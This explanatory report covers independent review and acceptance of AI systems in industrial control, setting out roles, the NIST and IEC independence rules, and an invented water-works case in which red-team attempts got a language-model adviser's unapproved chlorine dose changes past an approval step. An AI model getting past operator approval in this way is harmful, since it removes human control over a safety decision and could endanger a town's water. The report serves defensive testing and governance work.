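# Independent review of safeguard bypass findings and independent acceptance of AI systems in critical infrastructure

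## AI in industrial control and what a bypass finding is

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as pumping water, switching power grid breakers and changing railway signals. Operators, the organisations that own or run this infrastructure, have begun to connect artificial intelligence (AI) to it. Before a connection goes live, testers try to get past the measures meant to keep the AI from doing harm, and some succeed. Someone then has to judge how much each success matters, check that the repair holds, and decide whether the system may run. Review is independent when the reviewers have not built, sold, tested or commissioned what they are judging. Acceptance is the decision that one system, in one configuration at one site, may operate under stated conditions. It differs from certification, in which a third party attests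 that a product, process, person or management system meets a published standard.

Mistakes in industrial control have physical consequences. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), contrasts a failed AI model at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a failed AI control system at a utility, which may leave homes without power or water. The paper argues that AI adoption has outpaced the guardrails, repeating what happened in the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

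### The Purdue levels and the AI at each

The draft fourth revision of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) defines OT to include any programmable system or device that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do. This includes building automation and door-access systems as well as factory controls. The draft also expands the guide's introduction to OT sectors, including water and wastewater. The comment period closed on 30 November 2026.

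Engineers commonly sort a site's equipment with the Purdue Model, whose numbered levels run from the physical process to the head office. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom collaborated on it.

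| Level | What sits there | Established or potential uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators and other devices that touch the process | The devices supply data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which regulate a process automatically | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
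| 2: local supervisory | Control-room screens and the supervisory systems behind them, for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems for the whole site, including historians (databases of past process readings) | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to control-room operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents for business workflow; analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

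The main divide is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, the typical AI is a predictive model, which learns from past readings to estimate things such as when a bearing will fail. Large language models, which take a prompt in ordinary language and generate a response, typically work in the business layers above, on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input does not always produce the same response. One blocked attempt therefore proves little about the next, and testers have to report results as a rate.

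That divide may not last. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) describes companies moving AI out of supporting roles and into the control loop, the cycle in which a system measures a process and adjusts it. Some are exploring AI agents, software that acts on its own initiative, for mining and for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee writes that pressure from boards and investors is reducing the time for testing and the scrutiny of new vendors. Lee runs Dragos, an OT security company that benefits from such concerns, and gives no figures for these reductions. The trend toward AI in the control loop is still plausible, and it is why a failed safeguard in an AI product can now affect physical equipment such as a pump.

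### What the 2025 joint guidance asks for

Control engineers and computer-security staff often misunderstand each other when they use the words "safety" and "security", and the agencies define both. "Safety" on its own always means functional safety, which is physical safety in a plant whose systems could hurt people or damage property if they malfunctioned. Their definition, borrowed from NIST, also covers occupational illness and damage to the environment. "Security" means protecting information and information systems from unauthorised access, alteration or disruption, so that they stay confidential, intact and available. An intruder who alters a setting has breached security, and if the new setting injures somebody, safety has failed too. Safety can also fail without a security breach, for example when a worn valve injures somebody.

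The guidance has four principles. The first, "Understand AI", covers the risks that AI brings to OT, staff training and how developers build secure AI systems. The second, "Consider AI Use in the OT Domain", begins with whether the plant needs AI or could use an established tool, then covers data, integration with old equipment and what to demand of vendors, the companies that supply the AI or the product containing it. The third covers governance, testing and regulation. The fourth covers monitoring, human involvement in decisions and what the plant does when the AI fails. It is called "Embed Safety and Security Practices" in the introduction and "Embed Oversight and Failsafe Practices" in its chapter heading.

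The agencies recommend testing in stages. Operators start on infrastructure built for tests, where a crude imitation of the plant lets them repeat tests quickly. They then move to more realistic systems outside production, with real hardware in the loop. The AI should go into production, for more tests, only after "sufficient testing" outside it. The agencies do not say how much testing is sufficient or who decides.

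A red team is a group of people, sometimes aided by software, who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The agencies mention this practice in only one line, which lists regular red teaming among the checks on an example predictive maintenance system that can read plant data but cannot change anything. They do not say who should staff the team, what it should record or who should evaluate its results.

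The first entry in the agencies' table of AI risks is that someone may manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to cause wrong outcomes or to "bypass security and functional safety measures or guardrails". The impacts they list include functional safety risks and compromise that spreads from one system to others. In a separate entry on reliability, they note that language models can fabricate plausible but false information and conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They also advise limiting active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone in the control room notices them.

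Besides the usual notices about software vulnerabilities, the agencies want an AI vendor to disclose any indication that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A successful attack on a safeguard would often be one. An operator who writes this duty into the purchase contract is entitled to hear about failures that the vendor's own testers found.

The agencies' guidance does not require an independent reviewer. Its governance chapter lists senior leadership (including the chief executive and the chief information security officer), experts in OT, IT and AI, and cybersecurity teams, and it includes AI vendors where oversight needs them. It recommends regular audits but does not specify who should conduct them. An operator may do security audits and risk assessments itself or "obtain proof of the AI vendor conducting" them, so a vendor's audit of its own product is enough.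 An operator could therefore follow all of the guidance and still let the vendor's staff judge the vendor's failures. The guidance is also voluntary, according to the disclaimer at the end.

Existing standards do not clearly fill the gap. The agencies say that international technical standards for AI broadly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They insist that humans remain responsible for functional safety but do not specify who.

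### NIST's planned profile

More detailed American guidance is coming, though slowly. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced on 7 April 2026 that NIST would write a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, applying its general AI Risk Management Framework to that field. The profile should point operators to specific risk-management practices and help them state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on.

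The note pairs eight examples of AI with features that would make each more trustworthy. Agents that respond to cyber incidents would have tested and verified guardrails, plant monitors would resist adversarial input, and robots and vehicles would have redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, which always respond the same way to a given input. Sheh and Stanley also promise to address rigorous testing and the "heightened need for adversarial robustness" at every stage of a system's life. They don't specify who should do the testing or how independent of the developer the tester should be. The final profile could still answer these questions, since they ask for input on governance problems and on gaps in existing guidance.

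No public draft appears to have followed by early December 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the institute's topic page on AI, still pointed readers to the concept note when it was last revised on 30 September 2026. A search for the draft may turn up the Cyber AI Profile, a different document, which covers cybersecurity in organisations that adopt AI. Its preliminary draft came out in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026).

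### Safeguards and bypass findings

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or permitting a harmful action. It can be inside the model, such as training to refuse certain requests, or outside it, such as an approval step or a fixed limit in a controller. A bypass finding is a recorded test result in which a safeguard failed to stop an action it should have stopped.

A bypass finding depends on what the safeguard should have done. If nobody wrote that down beforehand, the red team and the vendor can argue indefinitely about whether it failed. A finding does not require actual harm, which cannot occur on a test bench. Not every bad output counts as a bypass. If an AI system recommends a foolish setting and the control-room operator rejects it, the system has an accuracy problem, but the safeguard worked. A finding also concerns one safeguard, not the whole plant,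 where other barriers may still hold. Disagreement usually starts over how much credit to give those other barriers.

Plant engineers have long used the word "bypass" to mean a deliberate, logged override of a safety function. For instance, a technician replacing a pressure sensor may get permission to disable the automatic shutdown that depends on it, so that the repair does not halt the process. The log shows who approved the override and when the safety function was restored. In a bypass finding, nobody approved the bypass, and the safeguard still seems to be working to the people in the control room.

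CISA and its partners use "bypass" for both a hazard and a remedy. Their introduction lists "safety-process bypasses" among the hazards of AI in OT, while their chapter on failsafe measures tells operators to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system. The confusion could do damage at a real site, because a shift manager who reads "bypass, dosing approval" in the plant's log will assume that a colleague authorised it. It is safer to call the engineers' practice an override and to keep the findings in a separate register.

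### An invented case: the water works

This section uses an invented example, with invented equipment and figures, of a water works that adds chlorine to treated water before it leaves for the town. A chlorine sensor and a dosing pump are at level 0 of the Purdue Model. A controller at level 1 runs the pump, and the control-room operator follows the process on a screen at level 2. The company now wants to add an adviser at level 3, a language model that reads plant data and proposes chlorine doses. Language models are typically placed at higher levels. The safeguard is an approval step, which should stop any dose change that the operator has not approved.

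A red team made 200 attempts to get past the approval step on a test bench that had no water and served no customers. The bypass finding is that 4 of these attempts, or 2 per cent, got a dose change through without approval.

The company can accurately describe the system as an adviser only while the approval step works. In those four attempts, no person decided the chlorine dose, which is the kind of safety decision that CISA and its partners would keep away from language models. The 2 per cent figure is the success rate of deliberate attacks on a test bench, so it does not predict the rate at the plant. There might be no attacks in an ordinary month, but an intruder who had learned which attacks work might succeed far more than 2 per cent of the time.

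The controller also has a separate limit behind the approval step, with no AI in it, that caps the dose whatever instruction arrives. This is close to the deterministic fail-safe that Sheh and Stanley have in mind, and it counts as a safeguard too once the company relies on it to contain the adviser. The red team aimed its 200 attempts at the approval step, so they give no failure rate for the cap. The cap would stop a dangerous overdose but not an unapproved cut in the dose, and water with too little chlorine can carry live pathogens to the tap.

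## Who tests, who fixes, who reviews and who signs

At the water works, the red team got 4 dose changes past the approval step in 200 attempts. People now have to decide whether those results are sound, how much they matter, what to change, whether the change worked and whether the adviser may run. A single manager making all five decisions would be tempted to fit them to the project schedule. Dividing the decisions among people with different interests makes it less likely that a finding will be dropped without anyone openly accepting the risk.

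CISA and its partners ask operators to agree on roles with the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator (the company that installs and connects the product), partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. They compare this to how cloud customers and providers divide responsibilities. The operator still has to work out what the roles should be.

### The seven roles

| Role | Receives | Decides | Must not also |
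|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | A test system, agreed rules and a written statement of what each safeguard should stop | Which attacks to try and what to record as a finding | Build or repair the system, or close findings |
| Vendor or integrator | The findings, with enough detail to reproduce them | How to repair the safeguard | Set the final severity of a finding, or close it |
| Independent reviewer | The findings, the raw test records, the repair and the retest results | Whether each finding is valid, how serious it is and whether it can close | Design the repair, run the tests or accept the risk |
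| Safety assessor | The plant's hazard analysis and the reviewed findings | Whether people stay safe if the safeguard fails | Design or run the protections under assessment |
| Security assessor | The network design, the access rules and the reviewed findings | Whether the defences work and who could reach the AI | Design or run the defences under assessment |
| Accepting authority | All the reports, including any dissent | Whether the system may run, and on what conditions | Rate findings or edit the reports |
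| Regulator | Whatever the law makes the operator submit | Whether the operator is meeting its legal duties | Design the repair or accept the risk for the operator |

The reviewer and the two assessors look at the same finding for different reasons. At the water works, the reviewer judges whether the approval step failed four times and whether the repair stops it failing. The safety assessor considers what an unapproved dose, too high or too low, could do to the town's water. The security assessor works out who could gain enough access to the adviser to attack it.

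Regulators' powers differ by country and industry. Some must approve a change before it goes live, while others learn of it at the next inspection. An operator should find out which applies before testing starts, because a regulator who wants a particular kind of evidence may not accept a substitute afterwards.

### Which roles one person or company can combine

Few operators can find a separate person for every role, but some roles can safely be combined. The vendor is often the integrator too, which is acceptable because both jobs are to make the product work. A red team can also do the security assessment if it had no part in designing the defences, since it gains nothing by hiding a weakness. The independent reviewer can serve as safety assessor if competent in both fields, but should write the two conclusions separately. Otherwise, a reviewer who trusts the dose cap might mark the approval-step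 failure as minor, and the register would no longer show that a safeguard had failed.

The vendor can't be the reviewer, because it would be judging its own repair and could lose a sale by being strict. It should attack its own product, but the operator should treat the results as the vendor's evidence and still get an independent test. The red team can't be the reviewer either, because it might report a false finding from a badly configured test bench or a false pass from weak attacks, and an outsider is more likely to notice the mistake.

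The reviewer should not also be the accepting authority. These are the two roles people are most tempted to combine, since both seem to call for a senior person with good judgement. But the accepting authority usually answers for the plant's output and budget, and so has an interest in the system running. That interest is legitimate, because somebody has to weigh the system's benefits against its risks, but it becomes a problem when the same person also rates the findings. Lowering a rating from "serious" to "minor" is easier than signing a statement accepting a serious risk. For the same reason, the accepting authority should not act as safety or security assessor.

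A regulator should stay out of all the other roles. If its staff helped design a repair or voted to close a finding, they would later have to inspect, and perhaps penalise, a decision they had taken part in.

### What NIST requires, and of whom

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) has the most detailed public rules on separating these roles. It catalogues controls, which are measures an organisation can adopt to protect its systems. A number in brackets after a control's name marks an enhancement, which adds to the basic control.

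CA-2(1) requires the people who assess whether controls work to be free of actual or perceived conflicts of interest over the development, operation or management of the system. According to NIST, this means that assessors do not assess their own work, share or compete with the interests of the organisation they assess, act as its managers or employees, or argue on behalf of whoever is buying their services. The same text allows independent assessments by "elements within organizations", which seems to contradict the rule about employees. The sensible reading is that an internal team can qualify if it is outside the part of the organisation that builds and runs the system.

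CA-8(1) applies the same standard to penetration testers, who try to break into a system with permission. Under the basic control, CA-8, a risk assessment guides how independent the testers need to be, but CA-8(1) always requires an independent tester or team. Red team exercises extend penetration testing to cover the organisation's ability to defend itself.

SA-11(3) adds an independent check on the developer's own tests. Under the basic control, the buyer requires the developer to test the system, keep evidence of the results, correct flaws and use a repair process that others can verify. Under the enhancement, an independent agent checks that the developer carried out its test plan and examines the evidence. The buyer must ensure that the agent has enough information, or the authority to get it. This requirement may be the most valuable part for an AI product, since the developer usually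 holds the model and the test records. The enhancement's weakness is that the buyer writes the independence criteria and NIST sets no minimum.

A companion document, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37), covers the signature. It assigns the decision to an authorising official, its term for the accepting authority, who is a senior person with formal responsibility for operating the system. Only the official can accept the risk. The official may appoint a representative to handle the daily work, but cannot delegate the decision or the signature. The official also decides how independent the assessors must be, which gives a person with an interest in the outcome some control over who examines the evidence.

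The other roles in the framework are close to those in the table. The system owner is responsible for buying, developing and running the system. The owner also gives the assessors access, receives their results, deals with the weaknesses and usually assembles the file for the authorising official. Assessors rate how severe the weaknesses are and can recommend corrections. NIST lets one person hold several roles if this creates no conflict of interest, and even lets an agency's chief security officer serve as an assessor. This is looser than the table above, because a chief security officer has often helped choose the defences.

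These rules bind US federal agencies, so they would cover a dam that a federal agency runs but not a town's waterworks, unless a law or contract extends them. NIST requires authorising officials to be federal employees, and adds only that other organisations "may have similar processes". SP 800-37 is voluntary for nongovernmental organisations. A private operator can still copy the controls into its purchase contract, which then obliges the vendor to comply.

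NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI, but has so far added little on independence. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of controls for predictive AI, with predictive maintenance as one of its two examples. The outline is for organisations that already apply NIST's moderate baseline, a standard selection from the catalogue that includes CA-2(1). It proposes penetration testing by the organisation and by the developer, but its lists include neither CA-8(1) nor SA-11(3). NIST called the lists incomplete and planned a public draft by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, showed no later draft when NIST updated it with the project's new name on 20 October 2026.

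### The roles in IEC 62443

Industrial companies are more likely to know IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, 2020) describes four main roles. The product supplier makes and supports the equipment or software. The integration service provider designs, installs, tests and commissions the system at the site, and the maintenance service provider looks after it. The asset owner, which this report calls the operator, runs the system and is accountable for its security risk.

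The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance notes that one company commonly fills several roles, acting as supplier and integrator and doing part of the maintenance. An owner can delegate any of the work, but accountability "must remain with the Asset Owner organization".

The guide's account of protection helps explain this. A supplier can deliver a product capable of meeting a given security level, but the product will meet it only if the owner keeps up the procedures that go with it. For instance, individual user accounts protect little if nobody at the plant removes the accounts of people who have left. If the equipment stays in service after the supplier stops supporting it, the owner has to find other ways to protect it. Only the owner is involved for the whole life of the system and can decide to stop using it.

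None of the four roles is an independent reviewer. In the guide's life cycle, the integrator puts the technical security measures in place and then verifies them. The owner checks its own operating procedures and approves the handover. An operator could fill every role and still rely mainly on the integrator's own assurance that the safeguards work. The life cycle is partly based on a committee draft that was open to change, so an operator should check current editions before writing these duties into a contract. Whichever edition applies, the operator will probably have to add an independent reviewer.

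### Choosing the reviewer

Five kinds of organisation could plausibly supply a reviewer. The entries below are rules of thumb, and a particular team may be much better or worse.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the plant | Knowledge of AI | Access | Cost to the operator | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's separate team | Little | Excellent for its own product | Full access to the model, little to the site | Low | Its employer wants the sale |
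| Operator's safety department | Excellent | Usually little | Full access to the site; the vendor may withhold records | Staff time | Has the same employer as the project |
| Outside laboratory | Has to learn the site | Good if it specialises in AI | Whatever the contracts grant | High | Wants the client's next contract |
| Government testing body | Usually little | Varies, sometimes excellent | Often depends on the vendor's consent | Low, but places may be scarce | The government may be promoting AI or own the utility |
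| Regulator | Good for the industry, less for the site | Usually little | Legal powers over the operator, fewer over the vendor | Fees, if any | Would later enforce rules on its own decision |

The vendor's team is the easiest to rule out as independent, because its testers and developers depend on the same sales. Separating the two groups will probably improve the tests, but it doesn't remove that dependence. The testers' work is still valuable as evidence for somebody else to check, as in SA-11(3). Some industries go further. For example, the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises US space programmes, publishes sample requirements for independent third-party penetration testing of all software in a system.

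The operator's safety department is a stronger candidate, especially if it reports to the board or the chief executive rather than to the manager who wants the AI. Another Aerospace Corporation sample puts assessors outside "the operational chain of command" and bars anyone who helped to develop, implement or operate the system. Many safety departments could meet those requirements, but they usually lack expertise in AI. For example, a safety engineer used to equipment failure rates may misread the red team's 2 per cent as the chance that the approval step fails on any given day.

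An outside laboratory with relevant experience is usually the best choice to lead the review, though there is a concern that it depends on whoever pays it. As a partial remedy for contracted assessors, NIST suggests keeping the system's owner out of the contracting, or at least unable to influence the assessors. At a utility, the board's audit committee could hire the laboratory. The operator has to check the laboratory's previous work, because accreditation doesn't establish its competence for this review. The accredited laboratories that NIST gives as examples evaluate the security of IT products and cryptography, and neither field covers attacks on an AI adviser in a water works.

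A government testing body can have excellent AI expertise and may have seen several vendors' models, but it is unlikely to have time to test at every plant. It may be most useful if it tests the product once and lets operators build on the results. The regulator works better as a check on the whole process.

### What a panel needs to know, and who should vote

A single reviewer is unlikely to know enough to assess an AI system in a plant, and NIST accepts that a sound assessment may take several assessors with different expertise. The panel needs someone who understands the physical process and how it can injure people, someone who knows the control system and its security, and someone who has tested that kind of AI. At least one member must also be able to interpret test rates. One person can cover two of these subjects, but the panel should record who covers which so that gaps are visible.

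Plant engineers often object that outsiders do not understand the plant, and they have a point. An AI specialist could spend days on the risk of a chlorine overdose, even though the controller already caps the dose, and overlook the risk of an underdose. Experienced staff also know things that are not in the plant's drawings, such as which sensor drifts in cold weather. CISA and its partners think this knowledge is needed even to assemble good training data, because rare safety-related situations are hard to record.

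The people who know the plant best usually work for the manager who wants the AI running. A mixed panel can use their knowledge without giving them a vote. Plant staff and the vendor's engineers explain the system, answer questions and correct mistakes in the draft report. They then leave, and the independent members decide whether the finding is valid, how serious it is and whether it can be closed.

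The plant's staff can still influence the panel, because they choose what to mention when they explain the plant. The panel should take important answers in writing, read the test records itself and visit the site. An engineer from a similar plant is particularly useful as a voting member, because that person can tell when an explanation sounds wrong. If the staff still disagree with the result, the panel attaches their dissent to its report, and the accepting authority reads both. This is a reasonable answer to the engineers' objection, because it gives them a full hearing and leaves the decision with people who have nothing to gain from it.

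### What a small utility can do

A water company with a dozen employees will have no AI tester, no separate safety department and little money for a laboratory. If an organisation is so small that the assessors have to come from the team that develops or runs the system, NIST's CA-2(1) allows independent experts to review their results for completeness, accuracy and reliability. A local engineer runs the tests, and the utility pays outside experts for a few days to check the results. This is weaker than a full independent review because the experts may not notice that a test is missing, so they should be able to ask for more tests.

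The utility can also reuse somebody else's assessment, which NIST allows under CA-2(3). It should consider its experience with the assessor, the assessor's reputation, how detailed the evidence is and what the law requires. A reused assessment can answer questions about the product, such as whether the approval step resists attack, but it can't show whether the utility's own controller limits the dose.

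Utilities can also share reviewers. Suppose five small companies want the same AI adviser, and a proper review takes six days for the product and two for each company's site. Five separate reviews would take 40 days. Sharing the product review would cut the total to 16 days, six for the product and ten for the sites. These figures are invented, but sharing saves time wherever most of the work concerns the product, provided all the companies run the same version with the same settings.

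Sharing reviewers between utilities creates its own conflicts of interest. Two utilities that review each other may both be lenient, so it is better to rotate reviews among at least three. A utility that has already accepted the same product also has a reason to find it sound, because a serious finding would reopen that decision. The best reviewer knows the process and comes from a utility that has not bought the system.

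If none of this is affordable, the utility can give the AI less control. CISA and its partners recommend designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An AI that receives data this way can recommend a dose, but a person has to enter it at the controls. A successful attack could still produce bad advice, so staff need to check what they enter, but it could not change the dose without them. A small utility can verify this limit much more easily than it can judge a language model.

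### The roles at the water works

The hypothetical water works is big enough to pay for a short outside review. Its audit committee hires a laboratory to lead a panel with three voting members: an AI tester from the laboratory, a treatment engineer from a utility that does not use the adviser, and a control-system security specialist who had no part in the project. A shift supervisor and one of the vendor's engineers advise the panel but do not vote. The next section explains how the company checks that the voting members are independent enough.

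| Role | Who holds it | What they do about the 4 successes in 200 attempts | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | A testing firm under contract to the water company | Records the attempts and hands over the raw results | Severity and closure |
| Vendor and integrator | The company that supplied and installed the adviser | Repairs the approval step and explains the change | Whether the repair is good enough |
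| Independent reviewer | The three voting members of the panel | Confirm or reject the finding, rate it and decide whether it can close | The design of the repair and the decision to run |
| Safety assessor | The company's safety manager, who reports to the chief executive | Judges what an unapproved high or low dose could do, and whether the plant needs a minimum-dose limit | The rating of the finding |
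| Security assessor | A second specialist from the testing firm, who did not design the network | Checks who could reach the adviser and from where | Closure of the firm's own findings |
| Accepting authority | The operations director, by name | Reads the reports and any dissent, then allows or refuses operation | The content of the reports |
| Regulator | The drinking-water regulator | Receives any notice the law requires and can inspect the records | Acceptance of the company's risk |

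## How independence is set, checked and recorded

The water company has hired a laboratory to lead its review panel, but coming from outside does not make a firm independent. The laboratory may have helped the vendor write its tests, or its contract may let the vendor delete parts of the report. An operator can check a reviewer in five steps:

1. Grade the worst credible consequence if the safeguard fails.
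2. Read off how independent the reviewer has to be.
3. Test the reviewer's ties to the vendor and to the operator's own project.
4. Record the answers and the decision, with a name and a date.
5. Repeat the check when circumstances change.

Safety engineers have graded independence since the 1990s, and an operator can use their scale for the first two steps. The scale mainly covers the reviewer's position in an organisation. It barely covers money or access to records, so the operator has to test those separately.

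### Grading the consequence

The grade is the worst physical harm that could credibly result if the safeguard failed. This excludes harm that would require a freak coincidence but includes harm a skilled intruder could cause, because the safeguard exists partly to stop intruders.

The operator should give no credit to other barriers at this stage. At the water works, the controller's dose cap might prevent a dangerous overdose, but the panel has yet to judge whether the company can rely on it. If the company counted the cap now, it would be using its own untested claim to lower the standard for the people who will examine it.

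### The IEC 61508 scale

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It requires a functional safety assessment, in which assessors judge whether a system is as safe as it was meant to be. The 2010 edition sets a minimum level of independence for the assessors. For the design and building of safety equipment and software, the minimum depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. For the rest of the life cycle, including hazard analysis, installation, operation and modification, it depends on how serious the consequences of failure would be. The two scales follow the same pattern, so one table can show both.

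| SIL | Consequence | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | Enough | More than the minimum | More than the minimum |
| 2 | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Enough in familiar cases | Needed in harder cases | More than the minimum |
| 3 | Several deaths | Not enough | Enough in familiar cases | Needed in harder cases |
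| 4 | Very many deaths | Not enough | Not enough | Needed |

The SIL depends on how severe an accident would be, how often the danger arises, and what other protection the plant has. An accident with several deaths therefore does not necessarily call for a SIL 3 function, even though the two share a row.

An independent person is separate from the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it, but can be a colleague in the same office. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work. An independent organisation has management and other resources separate from those of the organisations responsible for the work.

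SIL 2 and SIL 3 each allow two grades of independence, as do the consequences listed beside them. Four factors favour the stricter grade: little previous experience with a similar design, greater complexity, a more novel design and more novel technology. A pump shutdown that copies 20 earlier ones can take the lower grade. All four factors apply to a language model connected to a dosing system for the first time, so the operator should choose the stricter grade. The operator should record the reasons for its choice in each case.

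A note in the standard allows some flexibility over company boundaries. A large company may have a safety group with separate enough management and resources to count as an independent organisation. A small firm may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. The operator therefore has to check who controls the reviewer, not just who employs them.

### No SIL for a language model's safeguard

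For a safety function that the plant needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 means an average probability of failure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each higher grade is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The SIL scale was not written for language model safeguards.

The approval step at the water works failed in 4 of 200 attempts. It should not be called SIL 1, even though that failure rate of 0.02 falls within the SIL 1 range. A SIL figure is the average failure rate across the occasions when the plant needs the function, whereas 0.02 is the success rate of deliberate attacks. A SIL also requires a disciplined design process meant to keep systematic faults out, and nobody can yet show that for the behaviour of a large language model. The software tables in IEC 61508 mark AI for fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

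The consequence scale avoids this problem because it doesn't require a failure rate. The operator only has to work out what would happen to people if the safeguard failed, which a treatment engineer can do without knowing how the model works. IEC 61508 applies the scale to functional safety assessors, so using it to choose a reviewer of bypass findings is an adaptation, and an operator can't claim to comply with the standard on that basis. The scale also covers only harm to people, so an operator worried about pollution or a long power cut has to write its own equivalent grades.

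### Three other rules on independence

Many plants follow IEC 61511 instead, the version for process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. Its 2016 edition is much looser. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. Once the plant is running, that person must come from outside the team that operates and maintains the safety system. The requirement does not get stricter at higher SILs, so one experienced colleague from another project can satisfy it even for a function that protects hundreds of people.

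This is defensible for equipment with a long record, since any competent engineer can compare a new shutdown valve with thousands of old ones. An AI adviser has no such record, so a plant that normally follows IEC 61511 should still use the IEC 61508 scale for it.

Rule SVV-5 of IEC 62443-4-1, the product development part of the industrial security series, sets how independent testers must be for each type of test. Developers may run some automated checks themselves, while penetration testing requires a high grade of independence. The grades have the same names as in IEC 61508 but can require less independence. A tester from an "independent department" must not share a first-line manager with the developers, and an "independent organisation" can be a division of the same company that reports to a different executive. A vendor can truthfully say that an independent organisation tested its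 product even if the testers and developers work for the same chief executive. SVV-5 applies only to the people who run the tests, not to those who judge the results.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine products, installations or processes and report whether they meet requirements. The 2012 edition has three types:

- A Type A body is a third party. It has no part in designing, making, supplying, installing, buying, owning, using or maintaining what it inspects, and no link through shared owners or directors that could influence the result.
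- A Type B body is a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that does such work, and it inspects only for that organisation. An operator's safety department could qualify.
- A Type C body also belongs to an organisation that does such work, but it may inspect for outside customers and need not be a separate unit. It has to keep inspection apart from the other work, and nobody may inspect an item that they designed or made.

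An accredited body of any type has met the standard, so an operator can learn little about a body's independence from accreditation alone. The operator should ask which type the body is. Where the consequence calls for an independent organisation, only Type A clearly fits.

### The four ties

A reviewer can meet the required grade and still have a strong reason to be lenient with the vendor. The operator can check for such a reason by asking about four ties and requesting documents that support the answers.

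| Tie | Questions | Answers that rule the reviewer out |
|---|---|---|
| Line management | Who sets the reviewer's pay and could dismiss them? Does that person also answer for the AI project's deadline or budget? | One manager below the chief executive controls both the reviewer and the project |
| Money | Does any payment depend on the result or the start date? How much of last year's income came from the vendor or the operator? Who holds shares, or gets free services? | Payment depends on the result, or the reviewer owns part of the vendor |
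| Authorship | Did the reviewer design or configure the safeguard, write or run the tests, or propose the repair? | Yes, for anything now under review |
| Information and publication | Who chooses which records the reviewer sees? Who can change the report or end the access? Can the reviewer send it straight to the accepting authority? | The vendor or project manager can alter findings, or keep the full report from the accepting authority |

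Line management and authorship are the easiest to check, because organisation charts, job histories and version records usually show them. Authorship needs some care after the first round. Explaining why a repair failed is part of the reviewer's job, but a reviewer who tells the vendor what to build instead will be judging their own idea at the retest.

#### Money

AI evaluators differ on whether to take payment from AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, generally asks for a fair market fee. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the outcome, and grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not help evaluate it. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, has taken no money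 from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, criticises this arrangement, just after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised METR access much like an employee's. Gyges argues that METR is not financially independent if it accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens, because tokens are what AI companies sell. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

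The essay is a polemic, and some of it goes beyond the evidence. Gyges traces one grant to a funder backed by Anthropic investors but admits having no proof that the money was meant for METR. The size of METR's staff limits how much it can examine, but that is a different problem from bias. The points about tokens and revocable access are stronger. METR discloses its ties, which lets readers allow for them but doesn't remove them. METR would also count as an independent organisation on the IEC 61508 scale, but the scale doesn't cover free tokens or friends at the company, so someone has to check for those separately.

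Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar test, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to see anything will struggle to be operationally independent.

For a water company, a fixed fee is usually the most practical arrangement, because few utilities will find a laboratory that works free. The contract should set the fee before the work starts and make it payable whatever the result. The money should come from a budget that the project manager does not control. An experiment in Gujarat found that who chooses and pays the auditor can affect what the auditor reports, so these terms deserve as much attention as the laboratory's technical skill.

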